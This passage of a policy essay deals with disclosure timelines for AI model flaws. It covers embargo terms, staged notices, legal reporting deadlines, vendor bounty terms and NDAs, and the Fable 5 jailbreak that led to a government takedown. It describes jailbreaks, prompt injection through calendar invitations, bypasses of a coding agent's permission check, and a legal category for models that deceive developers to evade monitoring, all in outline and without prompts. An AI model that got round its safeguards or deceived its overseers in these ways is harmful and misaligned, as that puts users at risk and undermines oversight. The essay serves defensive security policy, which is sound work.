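To hold a vendor to a release-tied deadline, a finder would need four terms in writing. For the Fable example, they might look like this:

1. **A named version.** The next Fable model counts only if its main training run begins after 6 July on data without the letters. Anthropic confirms when it fixed the data for each release.
2. **A retest by the finder.** The finder gets access to that exact version a week before release and tries the original prompts and new variants against an agreed pass mark.
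3. **A latest date.** The embargo ends on 4 October even if the release slips or the retest fails.
4. **A retirement date.** Anthropic names the day on which it will withdraw Fable 5 or redirect requests to the repaired model. It keeps a tested filter on the old version until then, and it lists any cloud services with later dates.

The first term prevents a vendor from counting a renamed model as a repair, or from claiming after a failed retest that it had trained the new version too early to include the fix. The vendor would have to disclose a little of its schedule, but could do so privately.

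Under these terms, neither Fable release would end the embargo, so the finder would publish on 4 October. By then Anthropic would have had 90 days to build a filter. The finder could warn people that the model had memorised private letters and withhold the prompts if they still worked.

If the rule includes a firm latest date, it works much like an ordinary deadline that can end early. It helps most when a repaired version is due within a few weeks. For example, if the vendor expects to release that version on day 40, the finder can test it on day 33 and, if it passes, publish when customers can switch. If the repaired version is six months away, the latest date will almost always come first.

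## Telling some people before the public

An embargo can end at different times for different people and different information. Someone who finds a model flaw can separately disclose that it exists, which models have it, how it works in outline, and the material that reproduces it, such as the exact prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave did something like this in August 2026, when they revealed that an xAI model had a universal jailbreak but kept the method to themselves.

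Disclosing a flaw in stages helps most when retraining takes a long time. Suppose many companies use email assistants that run on a hosted model, the model obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations, and the vendor needs five months to train a version that doesn't. The table shows who could use each piece of information during that time.

| Information | Who could act on it | What they could do | What an attacker learns |
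|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Businesses that build on the vendor's models | Ask the vendor whether their products are at risk | Almost nothing |
| Which models have it | Businesses and users | Switch to a model without the flaw | Where to search |
| How it works in outline | Businesses, users, other vendors, governments | Disconnect the calendar; look for the same weakness elsewhere | What to search for |
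| The material that reproduces it | The vendor, other vendors, government testers | Test filters and new weights against the real attack | A working attack |

Other vendors need the prompts early, because an outline may not be enough for them to check whether their own models have the flaw. Users never need the prompts, and one sentence of the outline would be enough for them to know to disconnect their calendars. That sentence is also the hardest part to decide when to release, because a skilled attacker might work out the rest from it. Users can do little about a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, so in that case the argument for early notice applies mainly to vendors and governments.

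### Announcing that a report exists

Project Zero began publishing early notices as a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Tim Willis, who announced the trial, explained that Project Zero had been finding many flaws in chips and their drivers. The chip maker may have a fix ready long before the companies that use its chips add it to their own products, and an early notice gives those companies a reason to ask about a fix.

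Project Zero seems to be continuing these notices. Silvanovich does not mention them in her November 2026 announcement of shorter deadlines, but the project's website still links to a page for them. The warning people get from a notice on day 7 will fall from 83 days before the details are published, under the current 90-day deadline, to 23 days under the 30-day deadline planned for 2028.

Willis concedes that a notice may bring nothing but unwelcome attention when only the vendor can do anything about the flaw. Only the vendor can retrain a hosted model, but businesses that build on it can limit what it reads and does if they know what to limit. A notice in Project Zero's format would not include that information. To help businesses using the email assistant, a notice would have to mention calendar invitations.

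A notice may tell attackers where to look, but Willis argues that it helps them very little, because everyone already assumes complex systems have vulnerabilities. This is probably true of jailbreaks too, since some leading models have so many. It is less true of a notice that a particular model can recite private letters, because an attacker would then know what to ask for.

In the earlier example, attackers who knew about a flaw did 100 units of harm a day until new weights arrived on day 180. Suppose an early notice would let users avoid half that harm but might also help attackers find the flaw sooner. The table gives the rounded expected harm up to day 180.

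| Attackers' daily rate of discovery without a notice | No notice | Notice, same rate | Notice doubles the rate | Notice quadruples the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 790 | 390 | 760 | 1,400 |
| 0.02 | 13,100 | 6,600 | 7,800 | 8,400 |

If the flaw is hard to find, the notice isn't worthwhile if it more than about doubles the rate. If attackers would soon find the flaw anyway, the notice is better even if it leads them to it immediately, which would cause 9,000 units of harm. These inputs are invented, and half is a generous estimate for a notice that doesn't tell users what to avoid. When users can't act on a notice, its only benefit is the pressure it puts on the vendor.

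### Sharing between vendors

A flaw in one company's model often appears in others, so competing vendors have good reason to warn one another. In an early, undated statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic called for a process for developers to disclose risks and mitigations to each other, and said it was piloting one with other labs.

The Frontier Model Forum now runs a more formal version. Its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about several jailbreaks that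 Anthropic was publishing.

The agreement also limits how a company may use the information it receives. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, permitted uses include improving safeguards, testing models, and generating artificial training examples to correct a known safety gap. The last use could matter a great deal for flaws that need retraining, because an early warning may reach a vendor before it finalises the training data for its next model.

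It is hard to judge how well this works in practice. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, found it unclear how the agreement was implemented and used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models' safety. But the Forum has given no figures for how many flaws members shared or how long a warning took to reach the others. Its descriptions also don't explain whether members must ask outside finders before passing on their reports.

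Membership is another limit. The Forum has piloted sharing among six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025, CERT/CC notified seven companies about two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots, and three of those companies (DeepSeek, Mistral and X) were not in the pilot. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, but until it does, a finder who relied on it to spread a warning would miss some of the vendors that need one.

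### Legal deadlines for telling authorities

A vendor may also have to tell a public authority about a flaw during the embargo, even if it has no fix yet. Three sets of rules are especially relevant. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to models that could pose systemic risks, if their developers have signed it. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

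The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the California law's text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

| Rules | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or of a severe security incident | Early warning within 24 hours; full notification within 72 hours | Final report within 14 days of a corrective measure for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident |
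| EU code | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution |
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer may amend its report |

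A researcher's discovery of a flaw does not by itself start any of these clocks. The Cyber Resilience Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. EchoLeak would probably not have qualified even if this reporting duty had existed in 2025, since Microsoft said that no customers had been affected. If criminals used a similar attack to steal email through an office program, the vendor would have 24 hours to send a warning. A customer's complaint or a media report can start the clock, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so a finder's report with good evidence of attacks may start it too.

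It is less clear how the Act applies to jailbreaks, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot misuses the vendor's own service and may not break into anyone else's system. It is also unclear which AI services count as products. According to the law firm CMS, the Act covers software and hardware together with the remote data processing they depend on. A phone app that relies on a hosted model fits that description more easily than a chatbot people use only through a website. The Commission published guidance in July 2026 that, according to the law firm Noerr, addresses which software services the Act covers.

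The EU code would cover a jailbreak once it had contributed to serious harm, such as a major cyberattack. It applies if the developer thinks it reasonably likely that its model was responsible, even without proof. The release of memorised personal data might also count as a serious incident, with a 15-day reporting deadline, if it infringed EU law that protects fundamental rights. A jailbreak that a tester found and nobody used would at most be a "near miss", meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The code sets no separate reporting deadline for near misses, but a developer must include any relevant pattern of them when it reports a related incident.

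The code splits up some of the information about a flaw, much as a staged disclosure would. A developer's first report must identify the model, the harm and the chain of events, but the root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the incident, can come later. The developer therefore doesn't have to give the authority a working attack within two days.

SB 53 covers far fewer flaws. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A prompt that extracts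 private letters would not qualify. The xAI jailbreak gave guidance on chemical weapons, but it would qualify only if someone used it to cause harm on that scale.

The remaining kind of incident can occur without an injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The model might well need retraining, but the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days, however long the retraining took.

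These reports go to authorities, not to the public. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the vendor reports through a single online platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. Reports under the code go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals and summaries each year. A vendor could meet every reporting deadline while its customers knew nothing about the flaw, so a disclosure deadline is still needed. An embargo agreement should allow the vendor to make these reports, or the vendor may have to break either the agreement or the law.

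Authorities can leak too. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that the EU platform will be an extraordinary target because it will contain details of many flaws that attackers are using and vendors have not yet fixed. In exceptional cases, the national team that receives a report may delay passing it on for security reasons.

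### How Amazon's report reached the White House

A government that receives a warning may act on it much sooner than the finder or the vendor expects. Amazon's researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release on 9 June 2026, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*.

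Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., barely a day after Jassy's call, whereas Anthropic's deadline even for software flaws that attackers are already using is seven days.

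The people involved disagree about much of this. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. The source at Anthropic said that officials gave no details of the threat. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and should have fixed the flaw or paused access.

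None of these accounts mentions an agreed embargo between Amazon and Anthropic. An embargo would hardly have lasted, because Anthropic had to explain why its newest model was unavailable, and by that night the public knew that someone had apparently found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, soon gave Axios an outline, saying that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders would normally ask. The press accounts did not include the prompts, but the other three pieces of information were public more than two weeks before Anthropic restored the model with a new classifier.

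This case was unusual because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and security officials were worried about Mythos's hacking abilities before Amazon called. A report about an ordinary jailbreak is unlikely to produce the same reaction. But the case shows that a finder who tells a government can't control what it does next. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, which would leave officials less able to prepare for the most important flaws.

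Agreements between vendors would not necessarily have prevented this. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum's limits on use apply to companies that receive information. Amazon had found the flaw itself, so it could tell anyone unless another contract forbade it.

Anthropic responded by promising the government more notice. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic said it would quickly notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and give them its new safeguards to test. It also promised to join a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which the president had ordered earlier that month. It did not define "significant" or set a deadline for notifying them.

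Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Researchers who use it should assume US officials may hear about a serious finding well before any agreed publication date. The researchers could ask Anthropic to pass on only an outline and a severity rating at first, although officials would eventually need the prompts to test a fix.

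## What AI developers' rules and contracts say about timing

A finder who wants a reward, or a promise that the vendor won't sue, usually has to accept the vendor's terms for reporting flaws. Those terms can override the finder's planned publication date. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict what finders may publish, but neither company's public terms set a deadline for finishing a repair or a date after which the finder may publish even if the flaw isn't fixed.

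The table compares the terms of six developers. Its entries for Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI rely on two outside accounts: *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which covers policies up to August 2025, and the August 2026 essay by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both give more detail on which flaws these four companies accept than on when finders may publish, so several entries are marked "not reported".

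| Terms | Date | Are model flaws accepted? | Date for repair or publication | Who can hold back publication? | May other vendors be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security bounty | 7 May 2026 | Jailbreaks out of scope; separate email address | None | Anthropic, until it gives written confirmation | Yes, about similar flaws in their services |
| Anthropic, site-wide policy | 14 February 2025 | Jailbreaks out of scope; separate email address | None | Anthropic, until it gives written notice | Yes; Anthropic asks for a report to each one |
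| Anthropic, invitation-only jailbreak bounty | Launched May 2025; terms quoted August 2026 | Universal jailbreaks | None | Anthropic, even after a repair | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | July 2026 | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None; agreed case by case | Anthropic, until the two sides agree on timing | Yes |
| OpenAI, security reports | 20 November 2025 | Jailbreaks out of scope | None; discussed after a fix or mitigation | OpenAI, during the repair | OpenAI asks finders not to share details during the repair |
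| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | 25 March 2026 | Hijacked agents yes; jailbreaks no | None in the announcement | Not covered in the announcement | Not covered in the announcement |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | April and July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks | None | OpenAI, through a confidentiality agreement | Unclear |
| Google | August 2026 | Jailbreaks excluded; feedback buttons instead | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
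| Microsoft | August 2025 | Some AI flaws | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta | August 2026 | Jailbreaks excluded | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| xAI | August 2026 | Out of scope; separate email address | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Anthropic's four sets of terms

Anthropic's security bounty runs on HackerOne and covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. In the version of 7 May 2026, Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to tell anyone that a vulnerability exists "until you have received written confirmation from us". Anthropic doesn't explain what it will confirm, or when. The confirmation could mean that Anthropic has repaired the flaw, or only that the finder may publish. Either way, the finder needs that confirmation before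 publishing, however long it takes.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to complete its investigation promptly. It also tells researchers to follow HackerOne's guidelines, which allow them to publish as a last resort after 180 days without an answer. But Anthropic asks researchers to wait for written confirmation before publishing, which probably rules out that option. A researcher who published anyway might lose the safe harbour, which is Anthropic's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its rules.

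The safe harbour also makes it risky to attach a deadline to a report. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers its websites and applications, asks finders to include any plans for publication, so mentioning a date is evidently acceptable. But the safe harbour applies only if the report is "unconditional" and involves no threats. A finder who writes "I plan to publish in 90 days" is probably protected, but "I will publish unless you fix this in 90 days" may count as a condition or a threat, even though it puts much the same pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic alone decides whether a finder acted in good faith.

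The bounty terms include one example of a slow repair. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands, and people have found ways around this check. Anthropic is working on a broader fix and warns that it will probably close new reports of this kind as duplicates. This is sensible engineering and resembles a vendor's plan to fix many model flaws in one round of training. But a finder whose report is closed gets no reward and no date for the repair, and is still asked to keep the flaw secret. The duplicates also suggest that several people already know about the weakness, which is a reason to keep the embargo short.

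Anthropic's bounty and site-wide policy both exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic asks people to report them by email instead, and gives a different address in each document. It is unclear whether its request for silence or its promise to reply within three days applies to those emails. A careful finder would ask about both before sending the details.

The invitation-only bounty is much stricter. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could bypass its unreleased classifiers and extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants tested the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved to a similar programme for Claude Opus 4. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terms forbid participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent. The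 embargo would therefore continue even after Anthropic replaced the classifier or retrained the model.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, announced in July 2026, gives finders far more freedom. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other vendors. The programme pays nothing, and the announcement mentions only Fable 5, which has since had two successors. The programme also sets no default publication date. If the finder wants to publish in 30 days and Anthropic wants to wait for its next model, the terms as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them don't determine when the finder can publish.

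Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak. The timing supports this explanation, since Anthropic announced the programme as it restored the model, and Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic may also have treated cyber jailbreaks differently because companies can strengthen their software when warned about one.

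### OpenAI's terms and the gaps elsewhere

OpenAI (2025) asks people who find technical vulnerabilities in its products not to share the details while it works on a fix. Once it has "a solution or sufficient mitigation", it will agree on a publication timeline with the finder. Including mitigations helps because a vendor that needs months to retrain a model can begin discussing the timeline as soon as a filter works. However, OpenAI decides what is sufficient, and the discussion won't start if it never reaches that point.

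OpenAI also generally doesn't assign CVE identifiers to flaws on its own servers, so outsiders may have no public entry from which to work out how long a repair took.

These terms exclude jailbreaks, as does the public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March. But the bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least 50% of the time. CAISI found an attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 that worked about half the time, so it would have been at the threshold.

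For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI may pay if there is a direct path to user harm and the repair involves "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An agent that sends data to the wrong server might pass this test, because an engineer can change where the data goes. A tendency spread through a model's weights might not, because the only remedy is more training and nobody knows in advance how well that will work. The flaws for which it is hardest to set an embargo are therefore among the most likely to fall outside OpenAI's programme. Transluce similarly reserves advance notice for flaws with a feasible fix.

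OpenAI accepts universal jailbreaks only through private programmes. In April 2026, it challenged invited researchers to find one prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer five dangerous biology questions without triggering its moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the main reward from $25,000 to $50,000, but still required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

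Some other companies give finders even less to rely on. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they received no acknowledgement and had no way to track a report. They could complain about a particular answer but not describe the method that produced it. A separate form for unlawful content carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. xAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply.

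Piao and colleagues placed Google, Microsoft and Meta among the vendors that most actively encourage reports of AI flaws. Microsoft publishes a separate table for rating the severity of these flaws, and Google accepts reports of attacks that threaten its intellectual property by copying a model. But someone who reports a jailbreak to Google, Meta or xAI is outside the bounty programme, so the programme's terms may neither require the finder to stay silent nor protect them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that testing a model for harmful answers can itself break the developer's usage rules.

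### The dates vendors set for others

Anthropic and Google's Project Zero both give other organisations a fixed deadline when they report software flaws. Suppose Anthropic reports a severe flaw to a software project on 4 January 2027. If nobody replies by 19 January, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. It aims to publish on 3 February, or on 17 February if the project is making progress and receives the usual extension.

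If a researcher reports a severe flaw in Anthropic's own website on the same day, Anthropic should acknowledge the report by 7 January, but its terms set no later deadlines. They don't provide for an outside coordinator if Anthropic fails to reply, and the researcher needs Anthropic's written confirmation to publish in February.

OpenAI is more consistent about dates because it doesn't set any for others. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI writes, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines", and it normally publishes only with the vendor's consent. But it reserves the right to publish without consent, including when attackers are using the flaw, when the vendor can't be reached or has not acted with "appropriate diligence", and when the two sides disagree materially about severity or patching.

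OpenAI offers no such list to people who report flaws in its own products. When it reports flaws elsewhere, it generally does not join bug bounty programmes, so it seldom has to accept the kind of terms it sets for others.

Silvanovich, of Google's Project Zero, wants disclosure dates that don't depend on a vendor's agreement. But a person who reports a jailbreak through Google's feedback buttons has no disclosure date and nobody to negotiate with. This difference alone doesn't show that Google is inconsistent, because Project Zero deals with software vulnerabilities.

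Deadlines in software security have mostly come from finders and coordinators, such as CERT/CC and Project Zero, and few people would expect a company to impose one on itself. This partly defends vendors whose rules omit a deadline. But a bounty programme that makes publication depend on the vendor's consent also asks the finder to give up the power to set one.

Model flaws also take an unpredictable time to repair, so a vendor could promise a date and miss it through no fault of its own. This justifies caution about promising dates for flaws in the weights, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's security bounty, which covers ordinary code and excludes jailbreaks, sets no date. Anthropic runs much of that code on its own servers, so it should find a 30-day deadline easier to meet than many of the volunteer projects that it will give the same deadline.

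A better reason is that a public deadline would apply to every finder, including those who misjudge how dangerous their discovery is. Anthropic can train its own researchers and review what they publish, but it can't do either for outsiders. This is a strong argument for letting the vendor object to the release of a working weapons jailbreak. For other flaws, Anthropic could accept the same deadlines and exceptions from finders that it sets for others, and ask for more time when its own repair was exceptionally complex.

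### What 264 vendors' policies contain

Piao and colleagues took their sample of 264 companies from product lists published by Gartner, a technology research company. The lists covered nine categories, including AI models, coding assistants and data science platforms. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and a standard file in which websites list their security contacts, and found 168 policies. They sorted the contents into 15 elements, such as scope and legal protection, and analysed every passage about AI in more detail. To check their method, two of the researchers classified 100 passages separately and agreed closely.

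The study found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%, and a deadline means little where a company has no way to receive a report. Only 48 companies, or 18%, explicitly mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that make AI models did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

Piao and colleagues looked for service commitments, which usually state when a vendor expects to respond to a report or resolve it. These appeared in 65% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and 31% of those that didn't. Only about 31 companies, or 12% of the whole sample, therefore had a policy that both mentioned AI and included a service commitment. The commitments ranged from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible", and the percentages don't separate promises to reply from promises to repair. Anthropic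 promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but a finder can't infer from that when a flaw will be fixed.

Nearly half of the companies that accepted reports gave finders no guidance on publishing them. Such guidance appeared in 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of the others.

Three of the 11 policies that took a position on jailbreaks accepted them, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injection and 9 of 10 for copying a model. These numbers are small, but companies were more willing to accept flaws that exposed data or valuable technology than flaws that produced harmful text.

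Some of the reasons companies give for excluding a flaw concern its repair. Google said that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible", and OpenAI argued that model safety problems are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. Piao and colleagues find it worrying that vendors release products they admit they can't fully repair. Even if the vendors are right, that is a poor reason to refuse a report, because a vendor can't train a classifier on an attack it doesn't know about.

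The study is somewhat dated because it ended in August 2025, before OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme. It also left out many smaller companies that add a chatbot to an existing product. What a company does may also differ from its written policy. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

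### Advice from the UK government

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI published joint advice on programmes for reporting ways around a model's safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two bodies distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes and drew partly on UK AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the work as a test of how far methods from cybersecurity can help with generative AI.

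The two agencies broadly welcomed the new bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommend that a developer clearly define what counts as success, and review its safeguards and address any weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. They also want reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example by using unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing reports.

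The last recommendation would make deadlines easier to set, although it isn't about them. If a vendor can replay the reported attack at any time, it can record the first day the attack failed. Finders and vendors could then base an embargo on how long similar repairs took, a figure missing from nearly all the published cases.

Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the principles includes no publication deadline. The agencies leave open how developers should repair weak safeguards and handle attacks that work on several models, and how public these programmes should be. They also warn that sorting reports takes a lot of work and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. This caution is reasonable, because a developer without enough staff might collect dangerous reports it couldn't act on. But it leaves finders without official advice on how long to wait before publishing.

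### Confidentiality agreements with no end date

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that non-disclosure agreements have turned a limited embargo into an indefinite one. Under the older custom in software security, someone who found a flaw could privately warn other affected companies during the embargo. The agreements for Anthropic's and OpenAI's private jailbreak bounties require finders to get permission before saying anything about a flaw, and it is unclear whether finders may warn another vendor.

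Suppose a participant in Anthropic's invitation-only bounty submits a universal jailbreak on 1 August and Anthropic blocks it on 20 August. Without Anthropic's consent, the participant could not reveal, even years later, that the jailbreak had existed or that the repair took 19 days. The public would miss useful information about how quickly Anthropic responded, even if it reflected well on the company.

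Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". OpenAI's $50,000 reward is one reason to sign, but the company may reject the submission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite users of the forum Hacker News who complained that participants in the GPT-5.5 programme had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. Others objected that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a jailbreak.

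Strict terms could also make the public less safe. A confidentiality agreement binds only the finders who sign it, and some refuse and post their jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers may see them before the vendor does. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Vendors still have serious safety reasons for secrecy. In their private bounties, they ask people to look for methods that could help someone build a weapon, and a single published prompt could do harm before the vendor blocks it. Participants in Anthropic's bounty also tested unreleased classifiers, so attackers could have learned from an early account how to defeat a safeguard on the day it came into use.

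A jailbreak can remain dangerous after it is fixed, because variants may get past the new classifier and the same prompt may work on other models. For a weapons jailbreak, there may never be a good time to publish the full method. Vendors have a stronger case on this point than their critics acknowledge.

That argument supports keeping the prompts and the dangerous answers secret, but not the fact that a jailbreak existed, its severity or the date of the repair. It also weakens the case for not telling other vendors. If a repaired jailbreak remains dangerous because it still works on other companies' models, those companies need to know about it. Anthropic already lets finders tell them under its cyber programme, and in its site-wide policy it asks finders to do so for ordinary vulnerabilities.

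Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let the finder describe the work in general terms once the vendor had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. It would also allow reports to governments and other affected vendors. These terms would meet most of the safety concerns. Since even a general description can reveal too much, the vendor would need a chance to object to particular details, but an objection to one paragraph should not block the whole account.

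### Contracts with outside evaluators

Developers also sign contracts with organisations that test their models with internal access. These evaluators may see flaws that the public could not find, and they depend on the developer for that access. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe the flaws are.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

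OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

When fixing a flaw requires retraining, redacting a report and delaying it have very different effects. Suppose METR finds that a model obeys hidden instructions, and the developer needs five months to train a better version. METR could publish its report on time with only the attack text redacted, so that businesses could limit what the model reads. A five-month delay would keep businesses from learning about the flaw until the new version was ready. Delay is better only if publishing even the general finding would help attackers more than it would help businesses.

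This term lets OpenAI set the date unless the assessor can refuse a delay. If the assessor can refuse, OpenAI's request is much like a vendor's request for an extension, though the assessor might still agree to a long delay for fear of losing access later. A maximum delay written into the contract, such as 30 days, would spare the assessor from having to argue about each request.

METR is in an unusual position because it works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it finds a flaw in an OpenAI model that Anthropic's models probably share, it will need permission to warn Anthropic before the public report comes out. A developer that wants early warning of flaws found in other developers' models has good reason to write that permission into its own contracts.
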